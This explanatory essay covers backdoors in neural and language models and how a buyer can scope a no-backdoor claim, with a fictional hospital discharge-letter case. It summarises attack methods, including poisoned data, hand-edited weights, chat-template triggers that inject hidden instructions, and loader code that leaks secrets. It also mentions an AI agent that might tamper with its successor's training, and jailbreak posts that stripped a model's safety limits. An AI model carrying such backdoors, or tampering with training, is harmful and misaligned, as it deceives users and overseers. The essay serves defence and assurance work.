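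If such a stamp existed, it would work on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The method draws one set of five after another and tries to prove that no single stamp could work on all of them. It calculates limits on what each layer can output for every possible colouring of the stamp, so it doesn't have to try each one. If enough sets pass, a statistical test accepts that no stamp reaches a 90% success rate. For one network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, this took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

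Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks and found working triggers in backdoored ones. They also found fairly reliable triggers in some networks that were supposed to be clean, so a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Unlike a scanner's detection rate, this result doesn't depend on how the attacker made the network. Apart from a small, chosen risk of statistical error, it holds whether the attacker controlled training completely or just contributed data. But it only rules out stamps up to a certain size that work at least 90% of the time on images like those in the test set. A stamp that works 80% of the time, a faint pattern across the whole image, or a trigger that differs from image to image could remain. The experiment provides no evidence that the method would work on a language model with billions of weights and triggers of any length.

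### Why a general claim must exclude this position

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue that defenders should stop hoping for a complete inspection method. They edited the weights of image classifiers directly, without the original training data. Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The backdoors evaded many defences designed for poisoned training data.

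In their view, no defence will catch every edited network, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. They compare this to software, where no program can automatically find and remove all malicious code from other programs. They suggest that buyers ask the trainer to prove how a network was made, instead of asking whether an arbitrary network is clean.

Their experiments alone don't justify such a broad conclusion, since beating the defences of 2021 on small classifiers is weak evidence about all future defences. The later theorems make it much more convincing. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest and hostile files are almost statistically identical, and differ almost entirely in how the random numbers were chosen. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues note that in their hardest case, a defender could easily detect the trigger if they had the secret key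 from which the attacker built the function. Defenders can therefore use evidence about training to answer questions they can't answer from the weights, but that evidence would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code.

A buyer can also try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input no longer flips the result. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's change will be, and too much noise makes the model useless. This defence may be worth having, but it isn't evidence that the model has no backdoor.

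None of the undetectability theorems covers the shop's language model, so the shop has no proof that inspection must fail. That doesn't show that inspection works. The shop has no measured detection rate for vendors who prepared for its scans, and the results on signatures and circuits make it very unlikely that any fast method works on every possible network.

A claim that covers every kind of trigger and behaviour must therefore assume that no attacker controlled the training. The shop could still report its scans by writing, "One vendor controlled all of the training. We scanned the file for short, fixed triggers and found none. We assume that the vendor did not plant a backdoor of a kind our scans would miss."

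## What can justify excluding an attacker position

When the shop writes "we assume that the vendor did not plant a backdoor", a customer can fairly ask why they should believe it. The reason has to come from outside the model, such as a signature, a set of records, a proof about the training run, or the way a company controls its own staff. These support different assumptions, and a buyer who confuses them may have excellent evidence about a download but none about the company that made the model.

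### What a signature on the weights shows

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds on the shop's copy, the shop has exactly the file that the key's owner signed. A model registry, a catalogue of released versions and their hashes, gives much the same assurance if the buyer trusts whoever runs it.

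Signing therefore helps to exclude anyone who changes the file after its release, such as an intruder on a download site. It also protects against someone who replaces the model on the shop's own server. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties, calls this a model swap attack. It recommends signing checkpoints throughout development and regularly comparing the model in use with a reference hash. The comparison is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash.

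A signature is no evidence of how the publisher made the file. A hostile base-model supplier can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest one who trained on poisoned web pages.

A developer's signature often doesn't cover the file that people run. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into smaller, quantised files, and the signature on the original won't match the converted files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. A buyer who wants the signature's protection can download the signed original and convert it themselves.

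### Attackers who leave the weights alone

A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model expects. Fogel and colleagues studied an attacker who changes only this program and republishes the file. When a message contains a trigger, the altered template adds hidden instructions to the model's input. In tests on 18 models, the trigger reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, while accuracy without it did not measurably change. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

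This attacker contributed no data, trained nothing and edited no weights, so they hold none of the four positions. If the shop subtracted the genuine weights from those in the altered file, every entry would be zero. The shop could truthfully say that it had the publisher's weights, even though its assistant had a working backdoor. A hash of the whole file would reveal the change that a hash of the weights alone would miss.

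Fogel and colleagues point out that ordinary software has standards for this problem, such as SLSA, which uses cryptographic records to trace a program from build to deployment. Templates on model-sharing sites have no equivalent. The shop can check its own template fairly easily by getting the original developer's version and comparing the two by computer. Reading the template is less reliable, since the attackers' change took fewer than ten lines and a template may be hundreds of lines long.

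Some models also come with code that the buyer has to run to load them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a model author who hides hostile logic in this code. While the buyer fine-tunes the model offline on private data, the code makes the model memorise secrets such as passwords for other services. The model author later recovers them by querying the finished service. The attack success rate was above 98% in the standard set-up.

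A valid signature doesn't help here, because the attacker is the author who would sign the file. The buyer's records would also look fine, since they would show clean data and the buyer's own training script. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed permission to run code from their repositories. They also cite a study that found over 45,000 repositories with automatically run code across five platforms. None of the platforms isolated that code from the rest of the user's system.

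A buyer can avoid much of this risk by choosing models that load with a widely reviewed library. Otherwise, the buyer must make the same assumptions about the supplier's code as about the supplier's weights.

### Records of data and training

Records can show what went into a model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the source address and time for web text, the name of the model that wrote any generated text, and a log of every filter that changed the data. For the training run, they suggest a full record might include the weights, gradients, settings, random seeds and data batch at each step.

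Keeping all of this is impractical for a large model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) estimates that one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy at every step of a million-step run would take 810,000 terabytes, so a developer can keep only occasional checkpoints.

A list of components is much shorter. It names the base model, datasets and software behind a release, so if a data vendor turns out to be hostile, everyone who used its data can find out. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* points developers to technical documents on data supply chains and on tracing AI models.

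Accurate records exclude few attackers by themselves, but they make other evidence possible. In a separate blog post, Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If a poisoned document contains the trigger, the model may misbehave, revealing both the backdoor and the trigger. The developer would have to search only the training data, which is large but finite, instead of every possible phrase.

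This would take a lot of computation, and Banerjee doubts that companies would do it by default. As a rule of thumb, running a model on a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and generating the model's replies adds more. The developer would also have to recognise the bad behaviour. The method could still miss what Banerjee calls inductive backdoors, where a model generalises from harmless-looking examples to a trigger and a behaviour that appear nowhere in the data.

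An accurate record of training data may reveal little, as xAI's model Grok 4 shows. Its training data included posts from X, where a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published many prompts for getting past models' safety training. According to Banerjee, a prompt with little more than that name was then enough to remove the model's safety limits. Banerjee doesn't think anyone intended this, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. But an attacker could have written the same posts on purpose, and an accurate record would have listed them as posts from X.

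A dishonest supplier can leave the poisoned batch out of the record, so the buyer needs a way to check that the listed data produced these weights.

### Re-running parts of a training run

The obvious check is to repeat the training run and compare the results, but this costs as much as the original training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would need to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. A repeated run also normally ends with slightly different weights, because of small differences in how hardware performs the calculations.

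Auditors can instead re-run short segments between saved checkpoints. The auditor starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the recorded checkpoint Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

The denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.01 therefore means the two results differ by 1% of that distance, which could be hardware noise. A large error suggests that the record is false.

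Each check takes as much compute as the segment it repeats, so the auditor can't check many. If a run has 1,000 segments and the supplier falsified one, an auditor who re-runs ten at random has a 1% chance of picking the falsified one.

Choi and colleagues developed a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a model remembers a text best soon after training on it. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

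M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where a low loss means that the model predicts the text well. If the record is genuine, M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. A supplier who invented the checkpoints would have trouble producing these jumps in the right places. The test can also reveal that a supplier skipped some of the listed data. In experiments on language models, all of the checks together added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

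Choi and colleagues do not prove that an attacker couldn't defeat these checks, and the auditor must see the data and the weights. A worse problem for a no-backdoor claim is that, by their account, any method that uses so much less compute than training is nearly certain to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples. They aimed to catch suppliers who misreport a substantial share of their data, but 250 hidden documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

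### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training data can stay secret, but these proofs normally reveal the training procedure.

The supplier publishes commitments to the data and weights, which are fingerprints that stop it from changing them later. It then expresses the training steps as equations over whole numbers and proves that the equations hold. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, where every entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies such sums efficiently. For a sum of 2³⁰ terms, the verifier sends a random challenge in each of 30 rounds, and each round halves what remains to be checked. A supplier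 with a wrong total has a negligible chance of passing. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the supplier proves that each result appears in a table agreed in advance.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of these systems and their costs, producing a proof is slow because the supplier has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. Checking the finished proof takes seconds or less.

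The largest models with reported proofs of real training steps have about 13 billion weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of adapter training, each on one example. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds depending on the model, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments, and a buyer could check the result in under four seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step. They also list *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which reports shorter times using two to four processors.

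At 249 seconds a step, one pass through 5,000 examples would take about 14 days on a single processor, not counting any commitments. A vendor selling an important model might accept that delay for a small fine-tune.

Proving that every weight was trained as claimed is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of full training as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for language models. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with only 10.1 million weights.

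| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of training all the weights | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One step of training an adapter | 13 billion | 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step of training an adapter | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on an auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

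zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on texts chosen by an auditor. It doesn't prove how anyone trained the model, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, which stops the supplier from adapting the model to the test. For backdoors, this is only the acceptance test from Gu and colleagues with a guarantee that the supplier reported the score honestly. A backdoored model can still pass that test.

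Nobody has produced such a proof for the pretraining of a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. They propose instead that the developer publish fingerprints of intermediate results during the run, a separate device record the traffic between machines, and an auditor challenge the developer to prove randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a $100 million budget. They expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

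This is still a plan, with 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, was done correctly. According to the plan, nobody has demonstrated this for even a million weights. Kaizen handled ten million, so the claim presumably covers only proofs about the rounded arithmetic that AI chips actually perform, which older systems replace with whole numbers.

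The plan also relies on sampling. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries of a result will almost certainly notice if 1% are wrong, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, an auditor checking the same number will find no errors 99.5% of the time. Missing such rare errors may not matter much for the plan's immediate purpose of enforcing limits on how much computing power developers use, but it matters a lot for backdoors, which can depend on very small changes.

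### What a perfect proof would leave open

If a supplier could prove every step of a training run, rather than a sample of steps, the proof would rule out secret extra training. It would also rule out hand-edited weights, which is why Hong and colleagues recommended such proofs.

The proof would not rule out poisoned data. If the listed data contain 250 hostile documents and the supplier trains on that data exactly as stated, the proof is valid but the model may still have a backdoor. A supplier who keeps the data secret can include any amount of poisoned data. In effect, the proof limits a trainer who had full control to choosing the data and the starting conditions, and the buyer still needs a reason to trust those choices.

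The starting conditions include the random numbers. A supplier who provides initial weights and claims they are random could hide a secret in them, using one of the constructions that do this, and then train honestly. Requiring a standard program to generate the weights from a short seed makes this much harder, but the supplier could still try thousands of seeds and keep the one that best suits its purpose.

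Choi and colleagues require the supplier to fix the seed and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a matching record later. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly have the developer commit to its initial weights before training. But committing to a seed or initial weights doesn't show that the supplier chose them fairly. It is safer for the auditor to supply the seed after the supplier has committed to the data and code.

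### Attested hardware

Hardware attestation provides similar evidence with far less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs a statement containing that hash. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved training program can tell whether the machine ran it. An employee with a password to the machine can't easily forge the statement.

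The buyer no longer has to assume that nobody at the developer changed the training program, but must assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest and that the protection works. Xia and colleagues call this the main weakness of trusted hardware. The shop would probably accept the exchange, since it already depends on the same manufacturers for everything else, but governments that distrust each other might not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a few companies own the designs, and estimate that chips made specifically for verifying training would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

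Attestation leaves the same gaps as a perfect proof, because an approved program will train on poisoned data or start from a chosen seed if the supplier provides either.

### Controls on insiders

An honest company can still employ someone hostile. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to the training data, the filters or the released model. They also recommend logs that nobody can rewrite, and regular tests in which staff plant known bad examples to check that the filters still catch them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the danger that an insider may try to add unrecorded data, so the logs should cover everything the training run reads.

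Joint approval works well if the approvers are independent. If each of two approvers has a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that both are is 0.01%. But this calculation doesn't hold if one manager can order both to approve.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses the most concern about company leaders and state actors, for similar reasons. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as a model's undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. This is broader than a backdoor because it may not need a trigger, but the same people are in a position to plant either.

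Internal controls can thus support the assumption that no ordinary employee acted alone, but they do little to show that the company's leaders were honest. That requires evidence from people the leaders can't overrule. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which intelligence staff test the security of developers' systems, while private security companies try to poison the developers' models. Any monitoring system needs the same protection as the model, because someone with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor too, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns.

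An insider can now be an AI system as well as a person. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models inside government agencies can pose the same risks as human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted. Banerjee and Aarne add that an AI agent working at a developer might tamper with the training of its successor. If the shop assumes that only trusted people could edit its fine-tuning data, it should also check which AI agents could edit the data.

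There is little public evidence that developers have these controls in place. Banerjee and Aarne judge all the defences they review significantly underdeveloped, and say that many slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. According to Banerjee's post, developers routinely save the checkpoints that would expose crude tampering with the weights, but may be moving too fast to check them. Banerjee adds that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that nobody has published one for protecting models from tampering.

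*Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* is more optimistic, arguing that many countermeasures already exist and that the main obstacles are awareness, planning and implementation. Companies still have to implement them, though. These are outsiders' judgements, and a developer may well do more than it publishes, but a buyer can't justify an assumption with controls that the developer might not have.

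### What a buyer, a developer and a government can afford

The easiest measures for a buyer are those that protect the model file. Checking a signature, comparing a template and avoiding custom code might take a small buyer a few hours. But it can't repeat a pretraining run, and it has little power to demand a supplier's logs.

A developer already has the data and the checkpoints, so better records and joint approval mostly take staff time and cause delay. Making a run exactly repeatable takes more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6–8.2%, based on measurements with a 7-billion-weight model. On a $100 million run, that is $1.6–8.2 million for repeatability alone, without any proof. Current zero-knowledge proofs make sense only for small fine-tunes.

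A government can pay for auditors and pass laws that give them access to records no customer would see. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to publish voluntary security standards, set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and fund research.

A government can also buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. It then only needs to assume that the same attacker hasn't compromised all the developers, rather than that each one is honest. The shop could do this on a small scale by running two vendors' assistants and comparing their replies, at roughly twice the cost.

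### Whether exclusion empties the claim

A sceptic could reply that none of this justifies a claim that leaves out the most dangerous attackers. Hostile base-model suppliers and trainers with full control can do the most damage and are the hardest to detect, yet claims usually assume they are absent.

Some buyers cannot justify excluding the supplier. If a defence ministry is considering a model from a company in a rival state, the supplier is the attacker it is worried about. A no-backdoor claim that assumes the supplier is honest would leave out most of what the ministry wants to know. The ministry should find another supplier or strictly limit what the model can do.

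Most buyers, by contrast, have more reason to suspect a stranger than their supplier. Anybody can write a web page or republish an altered file, but few organisations can pretrain a large model, and those that sell one have customers to lose. As an invented example, suppose the shop estimates a 3% chance that a stranger tampered with its download and a 0.5% chance that the supplier planted a backdoor. If a signature check rules out the stranger, the total falls from 3.5% to 0.5%, a reduction of six-sevenths, and the shop can tell its customers that the remaining risk lies with the supplier.

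Stating the exclusion also lets other people challenge it. A customer can ask what supports the assumption, and may learn that outside auditors inspected the training run or that the shop is relying on the supplier's reputation. In the second case, the customer should trust the model about as much as they trust the supplier.

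## A scoped claim written out for one deployed model

This case is fictional. A hospital group wants a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. It downloads version 2.1 of an open-weight base model from the developer's own site. A contractor buys 12,000 pairs of notes and letters from a data vendor, fine-tunes the model on them, and sends back the new file. The group's engineers compress the file to 8-bit precision so it fits on the hospital's machines, and clinicians start using it as Discharge Assistant 1.0.

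The board worries that a certain phrase in a clinician's note could make the assistant leave out a penicillin allergy. It asks the engineers to sign the sentence "The model contains no backdoor."

### Who held each position

The case has two kinds of data contributors. The vendor, and anyone who wrote or edited its examples, could have poisoned the fine-tuning data. Anyone whose web pages the developer collected could have poisoned the pretraining text. The contractor was the fine-tuner, and the group's own engineers had much the same power, because they could have edited the file while compressing it. The developer was the base-model supplier. Nobody was a trainer in full control unless the contractor also helped make the base model.

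If the engineers argue that the file is clean because none of these people planted a backdoor, the argument fails once someone identifies a person they left out. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) address this problem with a side-claim, a condition that must hold for several smaller claims to establish a larger one. For example, when an argument goes through a system's hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Here, the side-claim is that nobody else could have changed what the assistant does.

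Checking the side-claim revealed two gaps. The chat template could change the assistant's behaviour, so the engineers compared it with the developer's version and found no difference. The machines that run the assistant could also change its behaviour, and the group has no evidence about them.

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. The group had overlooked AI agents, although the contractor had used one to run the training. That agent could edit the same files as the contractor's staff, so it belongs in the contractor's position. The list helps in checking for missing attackers but doesn't supply wording for an assurance case.

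### Rewriting the sentence

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of linked boxes for claims, evidence and assumptions. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, warns against using one broad word for several different things. "Model" is such a word here, since it could mean the base, the contractor's file or the compressed file. The engineers therefore begin by naming the file:

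"The 8-bit file of Discharge Assistant 1.0 contains no backdoor."

The standard also asks for one claim per box, so they split the sentence by position into five statements. The developer planted no backdoor in the base model, and no poisoned web page introduced one there. The vendor planted none through its data, the contractor planted none in fine-tuning, and the engineers planted none during compression. If all five statements and the side-claim are true, the file by definition has no backdoor. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims in every step of an argument to guarantee the larger one, because a weaker step may hide a flaw.

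Next, the engineers ask what evidence they have for each statement. For the base model, they have only a valid signature and a clean result from a scanner whose detection rate is unknown, so they have to treat the two statements about that model as assumptions.

They have better evidence about the contractor. They compared the weights and activations with the base model's, followed up the largest differences and found nothing suspicious. They also scanned the compressed file for short trigger phrases, and checked whether each candidate made the assistant repeat a fixed reply, omit an allergy or change a dose in letters based on 400 test notes. "The contractor planted no backdoor" is still too broad a claim for this evidence, because the scan did not look for triggers such as a date or a topic.

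SCSC advises authors in this situation to limit the claim to what the evidence supports, then revise every higher-level claim that depends on it. If the statement about the contractor covers only short phrases and three behaviours, the claim about the whole file can't cover more.

A claim can be too narrow to be useful. The standard gives the example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays", which may be true but is little help to someone deciding whether to approve it. "Our scanner reported no findings" has the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about something measured, such as a scan result, from a claim about something useful, such as the absence of a certain kind of backdoor. The board needs the useful claim and a reason to believe the measurement supports it.

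### How much the scan adds

To find out how good their scan was, the engineers planted 40 backdoors of the tested kind in copies of the model. The scan found 34 of them and raised no false alarms on 20 clean copies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite, and give this measure as one option:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

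Here e is a clean scan and c is the claim that the file has no backdoor of the tested kind. A clean file nearly always passes, so P(e | c) is about 1. A backdoored copy passed six times in 40, so P(e | not c) is 0.15. The weight is 0.85 / 1.15, or about 0.74, on a scale from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence.

If the contractor had chosen a file it knew would pass, both probabilities would be about 1 and the weight would be zero, so the claim has to include the assumption that the contractor did not prepare for these tests.

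The claim needs a similar assumption about the vendor, which is easier to overlook. Because the base model is public, the vendor could have fine-tuned its own copy, scanned it and adjusted the examples, although it would have had to guess the contractor's settings.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on such judgements, and 40 home-made backdoors are a small sample. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption the scan depends on.

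### The claim in full

The engineers send the board this text:

> This claim covers the 8-bit file of Discharge Assistant 1.0 with the hash 7c1e…90ab, used with the developer's chat template. We conclude that the file probably contains no backdoor in which a fixed phrase of up to ten tokens, placed at the start of a clinician's note, makes the assistant give a fixed reply, leave out a recorded allergy or change a dose. We have evidence that the data vendor, the contractor and our own engineers did not plant such a backdoor. Our scan found 34 of 40 backdoors of this kind that we planted in copies of the model. We assume that (1) the developer planted no backdoor, active or dormant, in the base model; (2) no poisoned text in the developer's training data left an active or dormant backdoor in it; (3) the vendor did not prepare its data to pass our tests; (4) the contractor did not prepare the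 model to pass them; (5) the two teams that compressed and checked the file did not collude; and (6) nobody hostile controls the machines that run the file. Assumptions 1 and 2 exclude the developer and the people who wrote its training text from what we tested. Assumption 1 also excludes anyone who controlled the whole of training, since that person would have had to make the base model. We make no claim about other planted behaviours, longer phrases, phrases elsewhere in a note, or triggers such as a topic, a date, a writing style or the length of a note.

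The table sets out the support for each position.

| Position and holder | Evidence available | What it supports | Assumption needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor: the vendor | Staff read all 12,000 examples; the final file passed the scan | The purchased data planted no backdoor of the tested kind | 3 | A trigger in the examples, or proof that the vendor rehearsed |
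| Data contributor: authors of web pages | The base passed a scan with no known detection rate | Very little | 2 | A working trigger in the base or in another model built on it |
| Fine-tuner: the contractor | Comparison with the base; the final file passed the scan | Fine-tuning added no backdoor of the tested kind | 4 | An unexplained change in the weights, or proof that the contractor had the tests |
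| Fine-tuner: the group's engineers | A second team repeated the compression and got an identical file | The engineers made no other change | 5 | A different result from a third team |
| Base-model supplier: the developer | A valid signature; a clean scan | The base is the developer's file | 1 | Evidence that the developer planted a backdoor |
| Trainer in full control: nobody known | The signature, the small difference from the base, and company records | Only someone who also made the base could have held this position | 1 | Evidence that the contractor helped to make the base |

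The evidence about the engineers is the strongest in the table. Because the same compression program always produces the same file from the same input, the second team's result rules out any edit, regardless of what would trigger the backdoor. Reading the examples took about 200 hours, at a minute each, and the readers could still have missed poisoned examples that looked harmless.

The group could strengthen the claim in the contractor's row by asking for the training script, checking it, running the fine-tuning itself on its own copy of the base model, and deploying the result. The contractor could then influence only the data and settings.

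### Recording what the group assumes

SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so a statement for which the group has evidence should appear as a claim, with the evidence attached. "The base file came from the developer" is a claim because a signature supports it, while "The developer planted no backdoor" has no such support and is an assumption. The notation has a separate justification box where the group can record why it finds a choice acceptable, such as the developer's reputation. This helps keep readers from mistaking a reason for trust for a test result.

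Under the standard, authors should also state each assumption separately. The engineers first wrote that "neither the vendor nor the contractor prepared for our tests", then split this into two assumptions because the group might later lose confidence in one company but not the other.

Adelard, which makes software for assurance cases, notes that an explicit assumption can mark a question that another party is responsible for settling. Assumption 1 works this way. If the developer publishes its own argument that the base is clean, the group could replace the assumption with a reference to that argument, but the group would then have to judge the argument for itself.

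A known objection that nobody has answered is different from an assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse, says a defeater can be defeated, reduced in effect, or accepted as a residual doubt. The six backdoors that the scan missed are a residual doubt, because the group knows about them and has decided to go ahead.

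Under Assurance 2.0, residual doubts are acceptable only if someone has shown that they pose negligible risk (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*). The engineers can't show that by testing the model. They may be able to reduce the harm instead, by having a separate program check every letter against the patient's allergy record and a clinician sign it. These safeguards would support a claim that the letters are safe to use, but they would add no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

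### How the claims combine along the chain

The contractor gave the group its own certificate: "Our fine-tuning added no backdoor to version 2.1 of the base." That statement could be true even if the file contains a backdoor inherited from the base.

The group has to combine three statements to reach a conclusion about the deployed file: the base was clean, fine-tuning added no backdoor, and compression added no backdoor. The word "dormant" in the first two assumptions covers a backdoor that the contractor's honest training might activate.

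The statements must also refer to the same thing. SCSC gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week but depends on one that holds only Monday to Friday. The contractor's certificate covers the full-precision file, but the hospital runs an 8-bit version, so the certificate alone doesn't support the final claim. The engineers closed this gap by scanning the 8-bit file.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple limit on how doubts accumulate:

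doubt about the whole ≤ sum of the doubts about its parts.

Suppose the group puts the chance of a backdoor at 0.5% from the developer, 1.5% from poisoned web pages, 0.5% from the vendor, 2% from the contractor, and 0.5% from its own staff and machines. The chance of at least one backdoor is then at most 5%, whether or not these risks are independent. If better tests halve the contractor's figure, this limit falls to 4%. Even perfect evidence that the contractor added no backdoor would only lower it to 3%, the sum for the other four sources.

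Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this sum for general use, because it makes confidence in a large argument look very low and treats every part of an argument alike. Their objection is clearly right when two pieces of evidence support the same statement. If the comparison would miss 40% of the contractor's possible backdoors and the scan would miss 15%, adding the figures would give 55%, making two tests look worse than one even though a backdoor would have to get past both. The sum makes more sense across the supply chain, where each doubt is about a different way to insert a backdoor.

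### Changing one fact at a time

If the contractor had also supplied the base, the comparison would no longer be evidence that the contractor hadn't inserted a backdoor, because it could have put the same one in both files. Assumption 1 would then be about the company the group was trying to test, which would be a trainer in full control. The group could still report its scan, but it would have to assume that the contractor was honest. The comparison could still reveal that somebody else had altered the file after fine-tuning.

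A more trustworthy dataset would reduce the total doubt only slightly. If the contractor had used the group's own past letters instead of buying examples, the doubt about the vendor would be replaced by a smaller doubt about hospital staff who could edit the letters. If the doubt about staff were 0.1%, the total would fall from 5% to 4.6%. The contractor could still edit the weights or add its own examples, and training on clean letters would not make a backdoored base model safe.

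The case changes most if the contractor keeps the model on its own servers and the group can reach it only through an interface. Then the group can't check a hash, subtract weights, compare activations or repeat the compression. It can send test notes and read the replies, but the contractor could switch to another model the next day. The group's strongest claim would be something like "On 3 November, the service answered our 400 test notes without omitting an allergy or changing a dose," and it would have to assume everything else about the contractor.

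An interface can also restrict who uses the model. If only clinicians can send notes, a stranger will find it harder to present a trigger, but the restriction doesn't affect whether the file contains a backdoor. A stranger's text could still reach the model if a clinician pastes in a referral letter the stranger wrote.

After the weights are updated, much of the evidence applies to an old file. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers had checked their method of judging test results against the previous version of a system. The requirements had since changed slightly, and without knowing more about the changes, they gave the old evidence a weight of zero. In their case, some evidence might carry over if engineers knew which parts had stayed the same. This is less likely for a neural network, because even brief fine-tuning can change nearly every weight.

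Suppose the contractor trains version 1.1 on 500 more letters. The group can keep its signature check on the base and its reading of the first 12,000 examples, but it has to read the new letters, repeat the comparison, the compression check and the scan, and issue a claim with a new hash. If the contractor moves to version 2.2 of the base, the group must also decide again whether to accept assumptions 1 and 2.

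### What reopens the claim

An update is easy to notice, but news about a supplier may never reach the person who wrote the claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. They complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." "Unless the base has a backdoor" is just as unhelpful, because nobody would know when to act on it. A useful card for assumption 2 might read:

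- Defeater: somebody reports a phrase that makes the base, or another model built on it, behave strangely.
- Statement affected: assumption 2, and therefore the claim about the deployed file.
- Monitoring: a named engineer reads the developer's security notices every week.
- Response: test the phrase on Discharge Assistant the same day, and suspend the assistant if it works.
- Remaining risk: a trigger that nobody has reported.
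- Status: open.

The danger on this card is realistic. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it and learned a weakness that let users get around its safety rules.

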